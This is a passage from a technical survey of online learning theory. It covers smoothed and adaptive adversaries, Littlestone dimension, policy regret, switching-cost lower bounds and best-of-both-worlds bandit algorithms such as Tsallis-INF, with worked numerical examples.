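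Randomising its predictions helps the learner only a little here. The opponent can toss a fair coin for each label, so every learner gets half of them wrong on average, which is 5,000 mistakes. Some threshold still fits all the labels. For any learner, at least one fixed sequence is as bad as this, so an oblivious opponent can force as many mistakes. *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning* (2026) notes that, when one rule fits every label, the best deterministic learner makes at most twice as many mistakes as any randomised one. This holds if learners may predict in ways that match no single rule in the class.

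The opponent needs extreme precision, since its last price has 10,000 binary digits. Lecture notes from UBC analyse a learner that predicts by majority vote among the rules that fit the data so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of those rules, so a learner that starts with K rules makes at most log₂ K mistakes. If prices have only 32 binary digits, the opponent can force only about 32 mistakes. The impossibility result therefore depends on unlimited precision, although an opponent can still force many mistakes if the rules have many adjustable numbers, even when each number is short.

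### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because they can give a single point either label but can never give 1 to the lower of two points and 0 to the higher. A learner can learn a class from independent draws, whatever the distribution, exactly when its VC dimension is finite. For independent draws and a class of VC dimension d, regret is of order √(dT) if the labels are arbitrary. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) notes that regret is of order d log T if one rule fits every label.

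The Littlestone dimension measures how many mistakes an opponent can force. It is defined using a tree of questions, where each question is a point and each answer, 0 or 1, leads to another point. The dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree in which every series of answers fits some rule in the class. With 1,024 cut-offs, the dimension is 10. With all cut-offs between 0 and 1, it is infinite, because repeatedly halving the interval gives such a tree of any depth.

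Littlestone proved in 1988 that, when some rule fits every label, this dimension equals the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) gives the counterpart for randomised learners, which uses the average length of a random path through the tree instead of the length of the shortest path. In *Agnostic Online Learning*, Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz extended Littlestone's result to labels that no rule fits perfectly. In that setting too, a class is learnable exactly when its Littlestone dimension L is finite, and the regret is then of order √(LT).

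### Opponents that cannot aim precisely

Smoothed online learning lies between these extremes. In each round the opponent chooses a probability distribution, and the point is drawn at random from it. The distribution's density may be at most 1/σ times that of the uniform distribution, where σ is between 0 and 1. If σ is 0.01, the opponent can concentrate the distribution on any 1% of the interval, but not on a smaller part. If σ is 1, the distribution must be uniform. The opponent may still choose the labels freely and react to everything that has happened.

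The idea comes from Spielman and Teng's work on the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programming that is fast in practice but takes exponential time in the worst case. *Online Learning* applied it to regret and showed that even exponentially small noise makes linear rules learnable, although their Littlestone dimension is infinite.

Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020), in *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning*, explain why smoothness defeats the halving opponent. Once the interval of possible cut-offs is narrower than σ, the opponent can no longer be sure that the price will land in it. If the learner places its cut-off in the middle of an interval of width w, it errs only when the price falls between its cut-off and the true one. This happens with probability at most w/(2σ), and each mistake at least halves w. With σ = 0.01, the probability of a mistake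 in any one round is below 0.0002 after 18 mistakes, so the expected number of mistakes over 10,000 rounds is less than 20. With σ = 0.000001, it is at most about 33.

That calculation assumes that some threshold fits every label. For arbitrary labels and any class of VC dimension d, Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, proved a regret bound of order √(Td log(1/σ)), up to lower-order terms and factors logarithmic in T. Their learner works with a finite list of rules:

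1. It chooses the list so that every rule in the class agrees with a listed one except on a share ε of the points. A list of at most (41/ε)^d rules is enough.
2. It runs Hedge on the list, which keeps its regret against the best listed rule to order √(Td log(1/ε)).

The remaining step is to show that the best rule in the class and its stand-in on the list rarely disagree on the points that occur. This is fairly easy if the opponent fixes its distributions in advance, because the points are then independent. An adaptive opponent can choose later distributions based on earlier draws, so the points may be dependent and the usual proof fails.

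Haghtalab and colleagues fix this with a coupling, which generates two random processes together so that one reveals something about the other. Suppose the opponent wants a point drawn uniformly from a set S that covers a share σ of the interval. The coupling first draws k points uniformly from the whole interval. If any land in S, it picks one of those at random as the opponent's point. If none do, it draws a fresh point uniformly from S. Either way, the point has exactly the distribution the opponent wanted. The probability of needing a fresh draw in a given round is only (1 − σ)^k. For σ = 0.01 and k = 2,000, the probability of needing one at any time in 10,000 rounds is at most 0.00002. The argument also covers every other smooth distribution, because each is a mixture of uniform distributions over such sets.

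The opponent's 10,000 points are therefore almost certainly among 20 million independent uniform points. Adding points cannot reduce the number on which two rules disagree, so an upper limit on disagreements among the 20 million also holds for the 10,000. Covering the extra points requires a smaller ε, but the regret depends on ε only through its logarithm.

No learner can do much better in general. An opponent can cut the interval into 1/σ equal pieces and choose one per round, which gives it as much freedom as an unrestricted opponent with 1/σ separate points. If the rules are thresholds on the pieces, their Littlestone dimension is log₂(1/σ), so the opponent can force regret of order √(T log(1/σ)).

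### When the learner does not know the base distribution

The density limit can also be relative to some other "base distribution", as when prices cluster around round numbers. The learner above needs to know that distribution to choose its list. Blanchard (2024), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure*, calls this a strong assumption, since learning from independent data requires no such knowledge. Without it, some class of VC dimension d forces every learner to make, on average, at least the smaller of

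√(dT(1 − σ)/σ)/12 and T/24

mistakes, even if one rule fits every label. Blanchard's own method, R-Cover, builds its lists from points it has already seen. Its regret is of order √(dT/σ) for arbitrary labels, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. For d = 1 and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms of T in the two middle columns, the results are:

| σ | Known base, √(dT ln(1/σ)) | Unknown base, √(dT/σ) | Unknown base, proved minimum |
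|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 215 | 1,000 | 83 |
| 0.0001 | 303 | 10,000 | 417 |
| 0.000001 | 372 | 100,000 | 417 |

For the two smaller values of σ, the upper bound for an unknown base allows the learner to be wrong in every round. In *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*, Liu and Roy (2026) find a similar separation between known and unknown bases for learners that forecast probabilities.

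Even when the base distribution is known, the list of rules can be too long to use. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) proves that reaching the √(Td log(1/σ)) rate takes exponential running time when σ is exponentially small. The paper also gives an efficient method with regret of order √(dT/√σ), which is about 316 for σ = 0.01 in the example.

*Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, October 2026) gave the first efficient method for an unknown base and arbitrary labels. In each round, the learner attaches a random number to every past point, which slightly favours rules that give that point one label or the other. It then predicts with the rule that best fits the past data with these numbers included. The noise keeps a single new label from completely changing the choice of rule. The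 method does not require knowledge of the base, σ or T, and its regret is of order d√(T/σ), within a factor of √d of the best possible rate, apart from logarithms.

### Which restrictions make learning possible

A density limit is only one way to restrict an opponent. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) lets the opponent choose from any given family of distributions and determines when a learner's regret per round can still shrink to zero. The condition for adaptive opponents generalises Littlestone's tree. An unrestricted opponent needs a point where both labels would let it continue, while a restricted one needs a distribution in its family that gives such points a probability of at least ε. Learning is possible exactly when, for every ε > 0, there is a limit to the number of rounds for which the opponent can continue. This limit is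 the Littlestone dimension if the family contains every distribution, and at most of order d log(d/ε) if it contains only one.

For thresholds, the simpler condition is that there is a base distribution such that any interval with a small enough probability under it also has a small probability under every distribution in the family. An opponent that can choose any one of 1,000 fixed prices with certainty meets this condition, although it violates every density limit relative to the uniform distribution. The condition fails if the opponent can name any price at all. For linear rules, a similar condition must hold in every direction. In both cases, a learner can succeed against adaptive opponents whenever it can succeed against oblivious ones, even without knowing the family.

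*Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* (Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin, 2026) studies which families of distributions allow a learner to learn every class of finite VC dimension. For every ε > 0, such a family must limit the number of separate regions that the opponent can hit with probability at least ε each. Without a limit, the opponent can arrange such regions in order and run the halving attack on them instead of on points, forcing mistakes in a share of the rounds proportional to ε.

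### When is the smoothness assumption credible?

The smoothness assumption is easiest to justify when noise enters after the opponent has acted. Haghtalab and colleagues give measurement error as an example. If someone tampers with a machine's temperature but the sensor's error is spread evenly over 1% of its range, σ is about 0.01. If the base distribution is known, assuming less noise than expected raises the regret bound only slightly, because the bound grows only with log(1/σ). Assuming too much noise is riskier, because the learner's list of rules may then be too coarse.

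An attacker who sets the input exactly faces no such limit. A customer can name a price to the last digit, and the sender of an email controls every character. Such an attacker can also resubmit one successful input repeatedly, which a density limit relative to the uniform distribution rules out. A learner could add its own noise to the inputs, but the guarantee would then cover its predictions on the noisy inputs, not the originals.

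Real noise may also be too weak when there are many measurements. If independent errors spread each of 20 measurements over a tenth of its range, σ is 10⁻²⁰. Linear rules on 20 measurements have a VC dimension of 21, so over 10,000 rounds the bound is of order 3,100 if the base is known and far larger than the number of rounds if it is unknown. In their work on simulators, Voitovych and colleagues similarly note that the bounds of efficient methods based on smoothness grow exponentially with the number of dimensions when the noise is normally distributed around an unknown mean.

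A simulator that produces realistic sequences of points can replace the density limit. Suppose some rule in the class fits every label. If the simulator is accurate and the learner can draw enough samples from it, regret is of order d log T, even when each point depends strongly on earlier ones. But the points must not depend on the learner's predictions, and the labelling rule must be fixed before the points appear. Those conditions may suit weather data, but they exclude an attacker who chooses each input after seeing the learner's last prediction.

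## What changes when the opponent reacts to the learner's choices?

An adversary is adaptive if it chooses each input after seeing the learner's last prediction. Each of the learner's choices then affects its current loss and may also change its later losses. Ordinary regret ignores the effect on later losses, so it can be low for a learner that does badly and high for one that does well.

### Why ordinary regret misleads

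Write ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) for the loss in round t of a learner that has played the arms a₁ to aₜ. Ordinary regret is then

Regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a).

In the second sum, the learner plays arm a, but the opponent still responds to the choices the learner actually made. Arora and colleagues call this a "peculiar situation".

Suppose that using arm 2 jams both routes in the next round, while using arm 1 leaves the jam probabilities at their usual 0.4 and 0.6. A learner that always plays arm 2 loses almost all 10,000 rounds. Its ordinary regret is only about 0.2, because the other route was also jammed in every round after the first. Had it always played arm 1, it would have lost about 4,000 rounds. A learner can keep its regret low by causing losses on the other arms too.

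Ordinary regret can also overstate how much a learner lost by not sticking to one arm. The opponent described earlier gives the learner's first pick a loss of 1 in every later round and the other arm a loss of 0. A learner that chooses by coin toss loses about 5,000 against it, all of which counts as ordinary regret. But a learner that stuck to either arm would have lost 9,999, because that arm would have been its first pick.

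Policy regret compares the learner with what would really have happened:

Policy regret = E[Σₜ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)] − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a, …, a).

The second sum is the loss of a learner that plays arm a from the first round, with the opponent reacting to those choices. Policy regret is about 6,000 in the first example and −5,000 in the second. It equals pseudo-regret when the adversary is oblivious.

### An opponent that never forgets

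No learner can keep policy regret sublinear against every adaptive adversary. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that punishes a single first move for ever. Take any learner, and let y be the arm it is most likely to pick in round 1, with probability p. The opponent sets its losses as follows:

- In round 1, every arm has a loss of 0.
- In every later round, every arm has a loss of 1 if the learner's first pick was y, and a loss of 0 otherwise.

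The learner's expected loss is p(T − 1). A learner that always played some other arm would lose nothing, so policy regret is at least p(T − 1). Since y is the most likely of K arms, p is at least 1/K. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, policy regret is at least about 5,000. Ordinary regret is zero, because all arms have the same loss in every round.

Randomising cannot bring p below 1/K. Full information doesn't help either, because the learner makes its decisive choice before it has seen anything, and nothing it does later changes the losses.

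A less extreme opponent can defeat Exp3 in particular. It repeats Exp3's calculations and sets each arm's loss equal to the probability that Exp3 will play it next. When Exp3 plays an arm, it divides the loss by this probability, so the arm's estimated total loss rises by exactly 1. Exp3 then favours arms it has played less, which pushes the probabilities towards an even split. With two arms, Exp3's expected loss is at least ½ per round, or 5,000 in all.

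Now suppose a learner plays arm 1 in every round against the same opponent. The opponent's copy of Exp3 adds 1 to arm 1's estimated total each round, so the copy's probability of playing arm 1 soon falls towards zero, and the loss falls with it. With the learning rate used for Exp3's regret bound of 167, the total loss is about 84. Exp3's policy regret is therefore more than 4,900, even though its pseudo-regret is still at most 167.

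### Holding each arm for a block of rounds

A learner can do better if the opponent forgets. Arora and colleagues call an opponent m-memory-bounded if each round's losses depend only on the current pick and the m picks before it. Their remedy works with any bandit method that has a sublinear regret bound:

1. Divide the game into blocks of τ rounds, with τ greater than m.
2. At the start of a block, let the method pick an arm, and play that arm for the whole block.
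3. At the end, give the method the block's average loss as if it were the loss of a single round.

After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent remembers only the current arm, so it sets the same losses as it would for a learner that had always played that arm. The block's total loss can therefore differ from that learner's only in the first m rounds, by at most m.

Let R(J) be the method's regret bound over J rounds. It plays T/τ blocks, and each unit of average loss stands for τ units of real loss. Adding at most τ for an incomplete last block gives

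policy regret ≤ τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

With Exp3's bound of √(2JK ln K), the first term is √(2τTK ln K). Longer blocks raise this term because the learner gets fewer observations, but they lower the second because the learner changes arms less often. For two arms, 10,000 rounds and an opponent that remembers one round, the bound varies with τ as follows:

| Block length τ | Fewer observations, √(2τTK ln K) | Opponent's memory, mT/τ | Bound on policy regret |
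|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 372 | 2,000 | 2,372 |
| 25 | 833 | 400 | 1,233 |
| 100 | 1,665 | 100 | 1,765 |
| 400 | 3,330 | 25 | 3,355 |

Setting the derivative of the first two terms to zero gives the best length,

τ = (2m²T/(K ln K))^(1/3),

which is about 24 rounds here. The bound is then about 2.4(mK ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3), plus at most τ. A game a hundred times longer calls for blocks of about 113 rounds and multiplies the bound by about 22, whereas a √T bound would grow tenfold.

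The learner needs to know m to choose this length. Arora and colleagues also give a version for unknown m, with blocks of (T/(7K ln K))^(1/3) rounds, or about 10 in the example. Its bound is (m + 1)(7K ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3) plus lower-order terms. The leading term is about 1,980 for m = 1 and grows in proportion to m + 1 rather than m^(1/3).

### Why the rate cannot be improved in general

Arora and colleagues left open whether another method could beat T^(2/3). The answer came from bandits with switching costs, where the learner incurs an extra loss of 1 each time it changes arms. This loss depends only on the current arm and the previous one, so this setting is a simple case of an opponent that remembers one round.

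Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, used a random walk to hide which of two arms is better. In each round, arm 1's loss moves up or down by a random step with a standard deviation of 1. Arm 2's loss follows the same path, shifted up or down by T^(−1/3), where T is the number of rounds. For 10,000 rounds, the shift is 0.046. A learner that stays on one arm sees only the steps of the walk and learns nothing about the shift. When it switches, the change in loss includes the shift, but the random step obscures it.

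When T = 10,000 and the shift has size ε = T^(-1/3), or about 0.0464, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε² = T^(2/3) switches, about 464, to detect the shift under noise of size 1. Making that many switches adds about 464 in switching costs. If the learner makes far fewer, it is on the worse arm about half the time, which adds about 0.0464 × 5,000 = 232 to its regret. Either way, its regret is of order T^(2/3).

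This walk typically drifts to a distance of √T, far outside the range from 0 to 1. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Koren and colleagues, 2014) avoids this with a "multi-scale random walk", in which each round's value is an earlier round's value plus fresh noise. Changing the last 1 in the current round's binary number to 0 gives the number of the earlier round, so round 180 builds on round 176. Over 10,000 rounds, no value is the sum of more than 14 noise terms, so the losses very probably stay in range. Each switch gives the learner at most 14 comparisons that can reveal the shift, so the learner still has to switch often.

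They conclude that, for some losses, every learner's regret is at least of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3)/log T, so block play is optimal up to logarithmic factors. The bound describes how regret grows and can be very small in practice. With the paper's constants, it is below 1 for two arms and 10,000 rounds. It also implies that, for some losses, a method with ordinary regret of order √T, such as Exp3, switches arms in a share of rounds that shrinks at most logarithmically as T grows.

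The table gives the best possible growth of policy regret for a fixed number of arms, apart from logarithmic factors.

| Opponent | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | √T | √T |
| Oblivious, with switching costs | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Remembers a fixed number of rounds, at least two | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Remembers everything | T | T |

With switching costs, the regret a learner can guarantee therefore grows faster with T under bandit feedback than under full information. This result depends on the shared random walk. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that if each arm's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a learner can keep its regret very close to order √T with only about log log T switches. *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* (2018) notes that a fully adaptive opponent can force linear regret when there are also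 switching costs.

### Opponents with interests of their own

Low policy regret might seem to be a stronger achievement than low ordinary regret. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, show that the two can be incompatible, so that a learner which does well on one measure must do badly on the other. A variant of their example has two arms and an opponent that remembers three picks:

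- If the last three picks were the same, repeating that arm has a loss of ½ and changing has a loss of 0.
- If the last three picks were not all the same, both arms have a loss of 1.

A learner that never changes arms loses about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. Its ordinary regret is also about 5,000, because the other arm always had a loss of 0. Yet no learner does noticeably better, since each change with a loss of 0 leads to at least two rounds with a loss of 1. A learner that alternates in every round loses about 10,000 and has almost no ordinary regret, but its policy regret is about 5,000. The variant needs a memory of three picks because in the published sketch, which uses two, a learner that plays each arm twice in turn does well on both measures.

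Such an opponent gains nothing from its own behaviour. The 2018 paper argues that a self-interested opponent is often more realistic, and proves that the conflict disappears if both players use stable learning methods with low ordinary regret. A method is stable if changing the last m moves it has seen barely changes its probabilities. Exp3 and Hedge both qualify, since the changes in their probabilities add up to order m√T over the game. If both players use one of them, policy regret is also of order √T for a fixed m. The comparison in this result changes only the learner's last m moves.

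Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, object that this approach requires opponents who hardly respond to recent play. Their example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Two players who minimise ordinary regret end up defecting, and each loses 0.8 per round. If both play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, each loses only 0.4. But tit-for-tat has linear ordinary regret, because ordinary regret includes the gain from defecting but not the retaliation that would follow.

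They therefore compare the learner with strategies that can also respond to the history of play. They prove that sublinear regret is then possible only if the opponents and the comparison strategy all have imperfect memory and the comparison strategy changes slowly over time. Liu and colleagues require the influence of early rounds to fade exponentially. Limiting the number of rounds remembered is not enough if players also see their own past moves, because an opponent that looks back one round can punish forever by following the rule "punish if I punished last time".

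Another option is to limit how strongly the opponent reacts. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) allows an opponent to remember the learner's entire history, as long as its total effect on the losses stays within order √T.

### Opponents whose reactions follow a fixed rule

The T^(2/3) lower bound relies on losses that drift over time. If the opponent always responds to the same behaviour in the same way, old observations remain useful and √T regret is possible again. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, studied this case in Markov games, where both players' actions also change a shared state. For each episode of H steps, the learner chooses a policy, a rule for acting in every state.

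In such games, the learner may have to try every policy even when the opponent has a fixed response rule and a short memory, because the opponent may respond to each policy in an unrelated way. With 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, there are 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, about 10¹⁵, and regret can grow linearly until T reaches that order. Nguyen-Tang and Arora obtain policy regret of order √T by also assuming that the opponent responds similarly to similar policies.

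Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, extends the √T rate to games in which the learner sees only partial signals of the state. The main assumptions are:

- The opponent reacts to the learner's last m policies by a rule that never changes.
- Its response varies smoothly with how the learner's policy appears from the opponent's side.
- A short run of signals reveals enough to tell different models of the game apart.
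- The true model is among the learner's candidates, and no candidate gives any possible sequence of events a probability close to zero.

The learner keeps every model that fits its data reasonably well and adopts the policy that looks best under the most favourable of them. It plays this policy for m − 1 episodes and discards the results, which gives the opponent time to settle. It then collects data for a number of episodes whose limit doubles each time, but stops early if the data contradict the chosen model. Without early stopping, the learner can keep playing a bad policy for so long that its policy regret is at least T/4.

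The resulting policy regret is of order H√(βdT) + mH log T, up to logarithmic factors, where d measures how many different policies the learner must try to pin down the model and β measures how much uncertainty the data leave. Arora also proves a lower bound of order √(dT), so the dependence on T and d is optimal. The method also works if the opponent's memory fades by a factor γ per episode, in which case 1/(1 − γ) replaces m, up to logarithmic factors. These results bound only the amount of data needed. Computing the best policy is intractable in general, even when the model is known.

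### Mistakes that cannot be undone

In all these positive results, the effect of a bad choice wears off. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, state this requirement without referring to an opponent's memory. They require that after any k actions, however bad, a learner that then discovered which environment it was in could catch up with one that had acted optimally from the start, apart from a loss that grows more slowly than k. For any list of such environments, even an infinite one, a single learner can achieve the best long-run average reward in every environment on the list.

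Being able to recover eventually from past choices is not enough for a learner to do well. Suppose arm 1 always has a loss of ½. Arm 2 has a loss of 1, but in some environments its loss drops to 0 once the learner has played it more times in a row than it has ever played arm 1. The drop may be possible only after some unknown number of plays of arm 1, so one failed test doesn't rule it out later. A learner that has played arm 1 for 5,000 rounds must play arm 2 for more than 5,000 rounds in a row to test it again. If arm 2 never improves, each test brings the learner's average loss back up to at least ¾. If the learner stops testing, it will miss the improvement in some other environment.

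When some mistakes are permanent, as with irreversible harm from an AI system, Ryabko and Hutter can guarantee only the long-run average that the learner can still reach after the worst possible start. Against the opponent that punishes one first move forever, that average is a loss of 1 per round.

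## Can one method do well in both random and hostile environments?

An opponent can make UCB1's regret grow in proportion to T, while Exp3's √T guarantee does not improve when the losses are random. A learner often cannot know which kind of environment it faces. A best-of-both-worlds method has near-optimal regret in both kinds without needing this information.

### Assume fixed odds until a check fails

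Bubeck and Slivkins gave the first such method in 2012 and called it SAO, for "Stochastic and Adversarial Optimal". A simplified version for two arms works as follows, where b is a number of order log T:

1. Toss a fair coin to choose the arm in each round, until the estimated average losses of the two arms differ by at least 24b/√t after t rounds. Let τ be the number of rounds this takes, and suppose that arm 1 looks better.
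2. In each later round t, play arm 2 with probability τ/(2t) and arm 1 otherwise.
3. After each of these later rounds, check whether the results are still consistent with fixed odds. If they are not, switch to Exp3.P, the high-probability version of Exp3, for the rest of the game.

One check compares the two arms, requiring arm 1's estimated lead to stay between 8b/√τ and 40b/√τ, which is one third to five thirds of the threshold that ended the coin tossing. The other checks compare two estimates for the same arm: the plain average of the losses the learner saw, and an importance-weighted average that estimates the arm's losses over all rounds. With fixed odds, the two should roughly agree. If arm 2 improves after round τ, they diverge, because the plain average still consists largely of old results while the importance-weighted average gives the later rounds their full weight.

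The learner tries arm 2 only about (τ/2) ln(T/τ) times after round τ, which keeps regret low if the odds are fixed. If the odds change, the checks limit the regret. As long as the checks hold, arm 1 still has the lower estimated total loss, and the learner's average loss on arm 1 is within about 6b/√t of that arm's overall average. The rounds on arm 1 therefore add only about 6b√t to the regret.

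The full version for K arms has these guarantees:

- With fixed odds, pseudo-regret is of order (K/Δ)(log T)² log K, where Δ is the smallest positive gap.
- With any losses, expected regret is of order √(TK) (log T)^(3/2) log K.

The constants are so large that the simplified learner would toss a coin for all 10,000 rounds on the two routes. Even if b were only 1, it would not stop tossing before round 14,400 with an estimated gap of 0.2. Bubeck and Slivkins describe their solution as a "theoretical proof of concept".

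### Why log T is out of reach for expected regret

SAO's regret under fixed odds grows as (log T)², compared with log T for UCB1. Auer and Chiang showed that whether a learner can avoid the extra log T factor depends on how one measures regret in the adversarial case.

Take any learner whose pseudo-regret under fixed odds is at most of order (log T)^β, with β less than 2. For any power γ below 1, an adaptive adversary can force this learner into an expected regret of order T^γ once T is large enough. That is close to linear. The adversary hides a change where the learner hardly looks:

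1. It starts with fixed odds. Arm 1 always has a loss of ½, and arm 2 has a loss of 1 with probability 5/8, so the gap is 1/8.
2. It divides the game into phases, each three times as long as the one before. Even the first phase has a length of T^α, with α just below 1, and there are still on the order of log T phases.
3. It picks a phase in which the learner rarely tries arm 2. Since the learner makes at most order (log T)^β such tries in the whole game, some phase contains at most order (log T)^(β−1) of them.
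4. When that phase begins, it lowers arm 2's probability of a loss to 3/8, which makes arm 2 the better arm.

The learner can notice the change only by trying arm 2. The probability that the few results from arm 2 look as if nothing had changed is about exp(−c(log T)^(β−1)), where c is a positive constant. If β is less than 2, this probability shrinks more slowly than any power of T. If β is 2, it can shrink like a power of T, which can be fast enough to make the expected damage small.

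A learner that misses the change loses about 1/8 per round against arm 2 for the whole phase. Its earlier gains over arm 2 offset less than half of this loss, because all the earlier phases together are less than half as long. If the learner starts trying arm 2 more often, the adversary restores the old odds, so the learner gains almost nothing from noticing the change.

This limit does not apply to pseudo-regret, which compares the learner with the same arm in every run. Suppose the learner plays arm 1 almost throughout every game. In one game out of ten, it misses the change and loses 500 more than arm 2. In the other nine, the adversary restores the old odds and arm 2 loses 1,000 more than arm 1. Expected regret compares the learner with the best arm in each game, which gives 500/10 = 50. The learner's average excess loss is about zero against arm 1 and (500 − 9,000)/10 = −850 against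 arm 2. Pseudo-regret is the larger of these two averages, so it is about zero.

An oblivious adversary cannot respond to the learner by restoring the old odds. A learner that detects the change therefore plays each arm while it is good and does better than always playing either one. Its regret in those games is negative, which offsets the regret from the rare games in which it fails to detect the change.

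Auer and Chiang used this idea to build SAPO, whose pseudo-regret is of order Σₐ log T/Δₐ with fixed odds and K√(T log T) with any losses. SAPO can try a bad arm only order log T times, which is too few for repeated reliable tests, so it uses weak ones. In a given test phase, an arm with fixed odds has up to a 21% chance of triggering a false alarm, so SAPO switches to Exp3.P only after order log T alarms. While a rejected arm keeps doing badly, SAPO builds up negative regret against it, which compensates for slow detection if the arm later improves.

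### Tsallis-INF, step by step

Other researchers started from an adversarial method and tried to reduce its regret on random losses. In 2014 Seldin and Slivkins introduced Exp3++, which adds random exploration to Exp3 to estimate the gaps between the options' average losses. When losses came from fixed distributions, its regret was of order (log T)³, which Seldin and Lugosi reduced to (log T)² in 2017.

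The gap Δ between two arms' average losses is hard to estimate from importance-weighted losses. For logarithmic regret, a learner should play an inferior arm with probability about 1/(Δ²t) in round t. In the two-route example, the true difference in total loss after 10,000 rounds is 2,000, but if the learner plays arm 2 that rarely, its estimate of the arm's total loss has a standard deviation of about 1,100.

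Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, avoided estimating gaps altogether. Their method neither switches nor adds random tries, and it does not need to know T:

1. Start each arm with an estimated total loss L̂(a) of 0.
2. In round t, choose the probabilities p(a) that minimise Σₐ p(a)L̂(a) − 2√t Σₐ √p(a).
3. Draw an arm from these probabilities and update its estimated total as in Exp3.

The first term in step 2 is the learner's estimated loss. Alone, it would put all the probability on the arm that looks best. The second term is the regulariser, which favours spreading the probability out. It is a form of Tsallis entropy, a family of measures of spread, with the power ½. Replacing it with the more familiar Shannon entropy gives Exp3. The solution is

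p(a) = t / (L̂(a) − x)²,

where x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Newton's method finds it in a few steps.

The table shows the probability of playing arm 2 on the two routes if the estimated totals equal their expected values. Exp3 uses the fixed learning rate for 10,000 rounds.

| Round | Arm 1's estimated lead | Exp3 | Tsallis-INF | Target, 1/(Δ²t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
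| 100 | 20 | 46% | 11% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 16% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.000006% | 0.23% | 0.25% |

Exp3 tests arm 2 too often at first and then almost never, because the probability of choosing it falls exponentially with arm 1's lead. Under Tsallis-INF, this probability falls as the inverse square of the lead, which brings it close to the target without knowing the gap Δ. Zimmert and Seldin find that with any power other than ½, the regulariser would have to depend on the unknown gaps.

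A refined loss estimate improves the constants. If the learner plays an arm, the estimate subtracts ½ from the observed loss, divides by the probability of playing that arm, and adds ½ back. For an arm the learner did not play, the estimate is ½. If an arm has a probability of 0.2 and a loss of 1, the estimate is 3 when the arm is played and 0.5 when it is not, instead of 5 and 0. The average is the same, but the variance is a quarter as large. Tsallis-INF uses this estimate for all arms except those with very small probabilities, and doubles the learning rate.

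### How √T becomes log T / Δ

The proof compares two expressions for the same regret. For two arms, let pₜ be the average probability of playing arm 2, the worse arm, in round t.

- For any losses, pseudo-regret against arm 1 is at most c Σₜ √(pₜ/t), where c is a constant, apart from smaller terms. Since pₜ is at most 1, this is at most 2c√T.
- With fixed odds, pseudo-regret is exactly Δ Σₜ pₜ.

Doubling the first expression and subtracting the second gives

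pseudo-regret ≤ Σₜ (2c√(pₜ/t) − Δpₜ).

The term for round t is at most c²/(Δt), which it reaches when pₜ = c²/(Δ²t). Adding these limits over all rounds gives about c² ln T/Δ. The first bound is high only if the learner plays arm 2 often, and then the subtracted amount is also large.

This argument still works if the pseudo-regret is at least Δ Σₜ pₜ − C for some constant C. Zimmert and Seldin call this a self-bounding constraint. The constraint covers losses drawn from a fixed distribution, losses whose averages change while the gaps between them stay fixed, and random losses that an opponent has partly altered.

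Their proof assumes a single best arm because it can leave only one arm out of the sum. They simulated one arm with an average loss of 9/16 and a growing number of arms tied for best at 7/16, and the ties did not increase regret.

The table gives proved bounds for the two routes. They apply to versions of all three methods that use the ordinary loss estimate and do not require T as an input.

| Method | Fixed odds, T = 10,000 | Fixed odds, T = 1,000,000 | Any losses, T = 10,000 | Any losses, T = 1,000,000 |
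|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 369 | 553 | no sublinear bound | no sublinear bound |
| Exp3 | 235 | 2,355 | 235 | 2,355 |
| Tsallis-INF | 295 | 406 | 567 | 5,658 |

At 10,000 rounds, Exp3 has the lowest bound in both environments. At a million rounds, the Tsallis-INF bound is about a sixth of Exp3's if the odds are fixed, but more than twice Exp3's for arbitrary losses. Tsallis-INF's regret grows at the optimal rate, up to constant factors. With the refined estimate, the leading term of its bound under fixed odds is Σₐ log T/Δₐ, about twice the Lai–Robbins rate when gaps are small and average losses are near ½. The bound also includes a 28K log T term, which is larger than the leading term on the two routes.

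### Two experiments

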